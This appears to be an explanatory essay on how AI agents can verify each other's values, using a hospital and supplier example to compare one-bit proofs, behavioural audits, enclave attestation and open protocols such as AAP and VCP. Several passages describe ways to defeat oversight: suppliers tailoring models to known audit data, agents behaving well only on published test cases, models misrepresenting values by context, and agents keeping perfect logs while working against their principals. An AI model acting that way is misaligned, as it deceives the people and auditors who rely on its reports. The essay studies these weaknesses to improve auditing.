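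Other evidence is more encouraging. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to send money with a tool that always returned an error. The more they said they liked donating to a recipient, the longer they tended to keep trying. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The refusals in a profile may therefore be more reliable than its ratings, but this needs testing.

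Most of these figures compare one model's values with each other, or one situation with another. The hospital wants to compare suppliers, and no experiment here directly measures how well a stated rating separates careful suppliers from careless ones. Still, the correlations are low and depend heavily on the method, so a proven 13 or a failed check is only weak evidence of how carefully a supplier acts.

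### Testing conduct instead

The supplier could replace the stated rating with a measured one. A range proof works just as well on a test score, so the cryptography can stay the same.

Watching a robot's actions can't prove exact alignment, so Brown and colleagues also looked for approximate tests. They aimed to ask as few questions as possible while keeping the chance of passing a misaligned robot and the chance of failing an aligned one within chosen limits. In small grid worlds, they tried rules of thumb for choosing the questions. In a driving simulation, they tested a robot by asking which of two driving trajectories it preferred.

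The provable tests can be short because they assume a rational robot, whose answers to a few questions determine what it will do in other situations. This assumption is doubtful for language models, which can express one set of values on a questionnaire and act on another.

Without the assumption, the hospital has to rely on sampling. An agent that mishandles 5% of requests for patient records has a 95% chance of passing one random test case, and about a 5% chance of passing 59 in a row. So 59 clean results would give the hospital 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 cases. The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the real work and that the agent behaves the same way during testing. Chiu and colleagues warn that strong models may misrepresent their values depending on the context.

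A valid certificate can also mislead. In the attack by Luck and colleagues, a company tailors its model to audit data it has already seen. The company trains the model honestly on the data it has chosen, the cryptographic proof is valid, and the company deploys the model it certified. But the audit assumed that the test data had no influence on how the company built the model, and in this case it did. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and test data didn't expose the attack.

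Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published methods and found six at least partly vulnerable, although some of those papers don't describe their audits in enough detail to be sure. Tests of values could fail in the same way. If a trade body published its test cases about patient records, a supplier could build an agent that behaved well on those cases and badly on others.

The remedy, which the researchers prove works, is to test the model on data independent of both the model and its training data. The company commits to its model before the auditor draws fresh test data. The auditor can't safely reuse cases once the company has seen them, so it needs a steady supply of new ones. The guarantee also covers only data of the same kind as the test data, so an agent that passed a test on billing records might still mishandle an emergency.

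### Who vouches for the result

An auditor could run the test and sign the committed score, so the supplier couldn't invent it. The hospital would still have to trust the auditor's competence and independence, especially if the supplier paid for the audit. It would also need to know that it is dealing with the agent the auditor tested.

Luck and colleagues describe the standard protection against a company that switches models. The company publishes a commitment to its model, which the auditor may sign, and then proves that each answer came from that model. Such proofs are still slow for large models. Rerunning a sample of recorded requests takes less computation, but it gives only statistical assurance.

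In either case, the commitment should cover the agent's instructions and tools as well as its model. Song and colleagues used an instruction to raise one model's rate of heavy decorative symbol use from 17% to 98%, though most habits changed much less. Further training can also make a profile out of date. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour to improve their self-descriptions, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the new descriptions partly fitted the old models. An audit result should therefore lapse whenever the supplier changes the model, instructions or tools.

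Gopalakrishna uses an enclave's attestation to show which program read the number. His design binds the attestation and the zero-knowledge proof to each other, so an agent can't combine a genuine attestation with a proof about some other number, or a genuine proof with another program's attestation. The governance team signs the identity of the approved program as well as the conditions. He tested the design only with a mock attestation authority, so the results show that the software's checks work together but not how real hardware would hold up.

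For an order, the approved program can read the amount from the firm's own records, but if it reads 13 from a profile the supplier wrote, the hospital learns only that the profile contains a passing number. Gopalakrishna's design doesn't include a behavioural test, but the attestation would be more useful if the enclave also ran one. The enclave could load the supplier's model and instructions, ask fresh questions, score the answers and seal the result. The hospital would still have to trust whoever wrote the questions and the scoring rules.

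Mnemom, the company whose software compares alignment cards in the open, claims it can prove that it computed a verdict on an agent's integrity honestly. Even if this is true, the proof covers only the calculation. The verdict could still be wrong, because a program can correctly apply poor criteria.

For some purposes, the hospital can rely less on the supplier's values by restricting what the supplier's agent can do. For example, it could release a patient's record only with proof that the recipient is on an approved list. Gopalakrishna notes that such a guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to perform the protected action. Even then, the hospital can't control what the agent does with the records it is allowed to see.

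## How full disclosure of values compares

The two agents could skip the cryptography and show each other their whole profiles. This wouldn't stop an agent from misreporting its values, but the agents could see exactly where they disagree and decide whether it matters. At least two projects have published protocols for this. Both protocols are specifications written by their own developers, so they show how open comparison could work but are weaker evidence of how well it works.

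### Two protocols for readable values

Mnemom's Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP) has three parts. The alignment card states what an agent values and what it may do. A log called AP-Trace records the agent's decisions. The "value coherence handshake" compares two agents' cards before the agents start work.

The handshake is an ordinary function call. A program supplies its own card, the other agent's card and a description of the task, and the function returns a compatibility result, a score and any conflicts. In Mnemom's sample code, the agent goes ahead if the cards are compatible. Otherwise it prints the conflicts, and a comment in the code suggests referring the matter to the principals or negotiating the task's scope. Mnemom's introduction to the software doesn't give the formula for the score, so the score is hard to interpret without the list of conflicts.

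Software can use the log to compare the card with the agent's later conduct. In a sample entry, a shopping agent chose between a product that scored 0.85 and another that scored 0.72 and was flagged as "sponsored content". The entry records both options, the choice, the reason for it and the values the agent applied. The software checks whether the agent stayed within its permitted actions and asked its principal when it should have. It also calculates how similar the entry is to the card and warns if the similarity is below 0.50.

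Mnemom calls AAP "a transparency protocol, not a trust protocol" and lists five limits:

- An agent can produce perfect logs while acting against its principal's interests.
- Conduct that matches the card may still be bad, because the card's values may be bad.
- The log covers decision points and can miss significant reasoning between them.
- The handshake compares declared values and can't verify that an agent holds them or will act on them.
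- Mnemom has tested AAP on agents built on transformers, the design behind today's language models, and other designs may behave in ways it doesn't capture.

A supplier that falsely writes 13 on its card would therefore pass the handshake as easily as it would pass a one-bit check.

In a March 2026 manifesto on the Value Context Protocol (VCP), Nell Watson makes a broader case for openness. She argues that people could once see what a digital service was doing for them, such as the price and route in a taxi app, and that agents take this away by reporting only "done". In VCP, each agent carries a *constitution*, a structured statement of the values and constraints that govern it. Two agents can exchange constitutions and evaluate each other's in milliseconds. Watson adds that others can refuse to serve an agent that won't show its constitution. She expects that without such openness, businesses'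 agents will exploit everyone except wealthy and technically skilled users, whose own agents will learn to resist.

A constitution comes with a digital signature and a hash, so the recipient can tell if anyone has altered it since the issuer signed it. VCP's *Security model* points out that malicious content can be signed too. An attacker could also substitute an older, weaker version, and each application has to prevent this itself by specifying which versions it accepts.

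VCP discloses much less about users than about agents. It reduces a user's private circumstances to yes-or-no flags. If someone learning the guitar lives in a flat with thin walls, next to a neighbour who works nights, a lesson platform sees only "noise_restricted: true", which is enough to suggest quiet ways to practise. VCP's *Core concepts* sorts a user's information into public items, items that need consent and private items. Private items are never shared, but the flags derived from them go to every platform without consent.

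These flags resemble the output of a one-bit check, but the user's own application sets them without proof. They also describe the user's situation in general, whereas a one-bit check answers a question that two agents have agreed on for one purpose.

VCP also has a one-line code that summarises a constitution by its style of interaction, strictness and the subjects it covers. VCP's *Module 2* compares the code to a film's age rating, which lets viewers know what to expect without seeing the film. Many different constitutions can share a code, so the hospital couldn't learn from a matching code whether a supplier refuses to resell patient records.

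There is little sign that anyone outside these projects uses either protocol to choose partners. In March 2026, the AAP code had six stars (user bookmarks) on Mnemom's GitHub page, though the company kept releasing new versions. AAP attaches its card to the Agent Card, a description that agents publish under the Agent2Agent protocol. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations that publish an Agent Card, but software that follows the standard could read only ten of those cards.

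VCP's developers released version 4.2.0 of its software in September 2026. According to VCP's *Getting started*, the claims that the software conforms to the specification come from the same programme, not from independent tests. In one demonstration, which is close to the hospital's case, two purchasing agents compare constitutions before one hands work to the other. But VCP's *Pick a story* describes all the demonstrations as "educational simulations, not deployment evidence".

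### One failed check, reported four ways

Suppose the hospital rates privacy at 14 and speed at 6, and the supplier rates them at 13 and 3. The supplier refuses to resell patient records. It also refuses to work on Saturdays, because of its owner's religion. The requirement is that the privacy ratings differ by at most 2, the speed ratings differ by at most 2, and the supplier refuses resale. The speed ratings differ by 3, so the supplier fails.

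How useful that failure is depends on what the agents exchange. In the table, the score is the share of conditions met.

| Exchanged | What the hospital learns | What negotiation can repair | What a later auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profiles | Every entry, including the Saturday refusal | The speed mismatch, and any problem the requirement missed | Both profiles, the requirement and the answer |
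| Conflicts only | The speed ratings are too far apart | The speed mismatch | The reported conflict, but not the entries behind it |
| A score | 0.67, so one condition failed | Little, unless the agents guess which condition failed | The formula and the reported score |
| One bit | No | Nothing specific | The requirement, the sealed profiles and the answer |

With full profiles or a list of conflicts, the agents can add contract terms to deal with the problem. The supplier could promise to respond to faults within four hours, whatever its general attitude to speed. The full profiles also show the hospital that nobody will come on a Saturday, which the requirement didn't cover.

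A list of conflicts also reveals where the two agents agree, because anything missing from the list has passed. The hospital can work out that the supplier refuses resale and rates privacy at 12 or more. It also learns that the supplier's speed rating is either at most 3 or at least 9, but it can't tell which unless the list includes the direction of the mismatch. The two agents would probably need to know the direction to negotiate.

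The score may be the worst of the four. A supplier that rated privacy at 3 and speed at 6 would also get 0.67 if it refused resale, although it would be a much more dangerous partner. A score also makes repeated probing easier, because an agent can see whether each change to its profile raises it.

A one-bit check gives the agents the least information about each other, but it can still let an auditor see their profiles. If both agents sealed their profiles in commitments, a contract could require them to keep the random numbers they used and open the commitments to an auditor in a dispute. The auditor could then recompute the answer and examine every entry without either agent seeing the other's profile. This fails if an agent has lost its random numbers or refuses to cooperate, although refusing would breach the contract.

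The agents could also disclose in stages, starting with one bit, revealing the conflicts only after a no, and showing full entries only for the conflicts they want to resolve. Most compatible pairs would never reveal more than a yes. But a hospital that expected to see the conflicts after a no could force one by writing a requirement that was sure to fail, so the agents should agree on the later stages before they run the first.

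### What agents can do when they can read each other

Full disclosure can expose a badly written requirement. For routine scanner repairs, ratings of 13 and 3 favour the careful option, as the hospital wants, so the hospital has rejected a suitable supplier by requiring speed ratings to be within 2. Anyone who reads the two profiles can see this, but a hospital that received only a "no" would probably conclude that the supplier was at fault. It might suspect the requirement if nearly all reputable suppliers failed, but by then it would have turned most of them away.

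Public profiles also let outsiders hold an agent accountable for what it claims. If the supplier publishes its refusal to resell records, a patient, journalist or competitor who discovers a sale can point to the broken promise. After a private one-bit check, only the hospital knows that the supplier made any claim, and even the hospital doesn't know exactly what the claim was. The logs in AAP and VCP are meant to help with accountability, but an agent's operator usually keeps them. The plans for VCP include a tamper-evident chain of log entries, but the released software lacks this chain and doesn't sign the entries.

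Game theory provides another argument for openness, because agents that can read each other's source code can sometimes cooperate when they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose the hospital and the supplier each decide whether to share data about equipment faults. Each gains 3 if both share and 1 if both withhold. If only one withholds, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Each gains more by withholding, whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents that choose separately both withhold and get 1 each instead of 3.

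In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz instead has each player submit a program that can read the other's before acting. Suppose the hospital submits this one: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, share. Otherwise, withhold." If the supplier submits the same program, both share and get 3. If it submits anything else, the hospital's program withholds, so the supplier gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching programs, so it is an equilibrium for both to submit this one.

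The trick is fragile, because one extra space makes the texts differ. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that both will cooperate. Let *P* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of *P* existed, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true. The programs can therefore prove that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. Löb's theorem states that whenever they can prove this, they can also prove *P* itself, so both find that proof and cooperate.

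No method can predict what every possible program will do, so FairBot will sometimes fail to find a proof about a partner that would have cooperated. Agents built on neural networks are even harder to read, because their behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that mean little to another agent. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by writing each agent's strategy as source code and having a language model read it. The model writes a reply to the other side's code, then improves it using the results of trial games and software tests. They report that the method solves several simple coordination games and a grid world where agents must cooperate to collect food. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first using language models as approximate readers of code.

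A supplier's agent that is itself a language model has no such readable strategy, and its value profile is a poor substitute because stated values are weak evidence of conduct. Cooperation of this kind also doesn't always require full disclosure. FairBot needs only one fact, that the other program will cooperate with it. If the supplier could prove that fact while keeping its code hidden, one bit would be enough. *Zero-Knowledge Cooperation* attempts this.

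### What readers can do with a profile

An agent that can read another party's profile can use it against that party. A sample rule in VCP's documentation forbids an agent to recommend anything above the user's budget unless the user explicitly asks for premium options. A seller's agent that could read this rule would know to get around it by persuading the user to ask. Watson wants constitutions to protect users from such agents, but agents that can read a constitution can also find its exceptions. The hospital has the same problem if its profile shows how much it would give up to protect patients' privacy. Full disclosure also makes gaming easier, because suppliers can copy declarations that have worked for others.

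Data-protection law favours secrecy when a profile contains information about people. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions or health, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. If the supplier is a small firm with one well-known owner, its refusal to work on Saturdays may reveal that person's religion. A hospital that needs only a yes or no would struggle to show that it needed to see that entry.

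The GDPR protects people, so it wouldn't stop the hospital from reading a large company's views on delivery times. One-bit answers don't automatically comply with it, because a yes to "the owner has no religious objection to this work" is still information about the owner's beliefs. VCP's flags could raise the same problem, since one of them is called "health_considerations". A sample sharing policy in VCP requires consent for that flag, but according to VCP's security page, such flags go to every platform. Article 5 of the GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, so a hospital can't simply delete every record of a check.

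Regulation 2024/1183, which creates digital identity wallets for people and organisations in the EU, comes closer to endorsing the cryptographic approach. The wallets must let users share only some of their data. The regulation's preamble also urges member states to build in techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, so that a service can confirm a statement without seeing the data behind it. Organisations must register which data they intend to request from users and may not ask for more. The regulation covers facts such as a person's age or qualifications, not the values of AI agents. But a similar registration rule would make it harder for a hospital to hide probing questions in a requirement.

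### When refusing to prove counts as failing

Proofs that are easy to produce could destroy the secrecy they are supposed to protect. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), each showed why sellers who can prove the quality of their products may have to do so, an argument economists call *unravelling*.

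Suppose hospitals pay more to suppliers they believe have higher privacy ratings, and that every rating from 0 to 15 is equally common. If no supplier proves its rating, hospitals assume each one has the average, 7.5. A supplier with a 15 therefore gains by proving its rating. The average among the remaining suppliers then falls to 7, so a supplier with a 14 gains by proving its rating too. This continues down the scale until only suppliers with a 0, which have nothing to gain, stay silent, and hospitals treat silence as a 0.

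With the single requirement "at least 12", this takes only one step. Suppliers that can pass do so, and hospitals conclude that the silent ones are rated between 0 and 11. Hospitals can't tell a 10 from a 0, so in that respect a one-bit check protects suppliers that fail it. But if hospitals also accepted stronger proofs, a supplier with a 15 would volunteer a proof of "at least 15" to stand out from the 12s, 13s and 14s. The 14s would then prove "at least 14", and so on, until a proof of "at least 12" showed that the rating was exactly 12. A one-bit check therefore keeps exact ratings secret only if both sides refuse to use finer proofs.

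For the full argument to hold, suppliers must know their own ratings and be unable to fake a proof. Hospitals must know that suppliers can prove their ratings and must be sceptical of those that stay silent. Everyone must also agree on which ratings are better, and a proof must cost almost nothing.

If proving a rating has a downside, suppliers with low ratings can stay silent. Suppose a proof harms a supplier as much as losing 2 rating points would. Hospitals might then treat every silent supplier as a 1.5, the average of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A supplier with a 3 would get the equivalent of 3 − 2 = 1 by proving its rating, so it would stay silent. A supplier with a 4 would get 2, so it would prove its rating. Computing a threshold proof takes only milliseconds, so the harm is more likely to come from the information that the proof gives away.

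Silence is also weaker evidence of a low rating if many suppliers can't run the check. Suppose a quarter of all suppliers have a rating of at least 12, and all of those able to prove it do so. The table shows how likely a silent supplier is to meet the requirement, assuming the ability to run the check is unrelated to the rating.

| Suppliers able to run the check | Chance that a silent one meets the requirement |
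|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 6% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 1% | 25% |

The present situation is like the bottom row, since there is little sign that anyone uses even the open protocols. A hospital that rejected every silent supplier today would reject nearly everyone and learn almost nothing about their values. If the software became common, silence would count heavily against a supplier. Watson's rule that others may refuse an agent that won't show its constitution would speed up adoption, because agents could be refused for staying silent, whatever their reasons.

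The argument also applies less well to values than to product quality, because people disagree about which values are better. One customer may admire the supplier's refusal to work on Saturdays and another may dislike it, so customers have no obvious worst case to assume when the supplier stays silent. In a check that requires two hidden ratings to be close, a supplier can't tell which ratings would pass.

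### Disclosure that depends on a promise

Unravelling can also fail because facts that would reassure a partner could also help that partner take advantage of whoever disclosed them. The hospital might want to reveal its privacy rating of 14 so that the supplier can design a suitable service, but the supplier could also use the rating to justify a higher price.

Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton address this problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022). In their model, an agent can make its disclosure depend on what the other agent has committed to do. The hospital's program would reveal the 14 only if the supplier's program was bound not to raise the price in response. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can capture all the available mutual gains without a mediator, even though each starts with private information.

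The two programs' decisions could depend on each other in an endless loop, as with FairBot. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton build on a method in which each program usually simulates the other but, with a small probability, goes ahead without checking. This guarantees that the chain of simulations eventually stops, but it also creates a small chance of disclosing to the wrong partner. The method still assumes that each agent can read the other's program and that the program it reads is the one that will run.

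For a single price, the agents can use a simpler method. The supplier commits to a sealed quote, the hospital reveals its 14, and the supplier then opens the quote. The supplier can't base that quote on the 14, but it will still know the number when the contract comes up for renewal.
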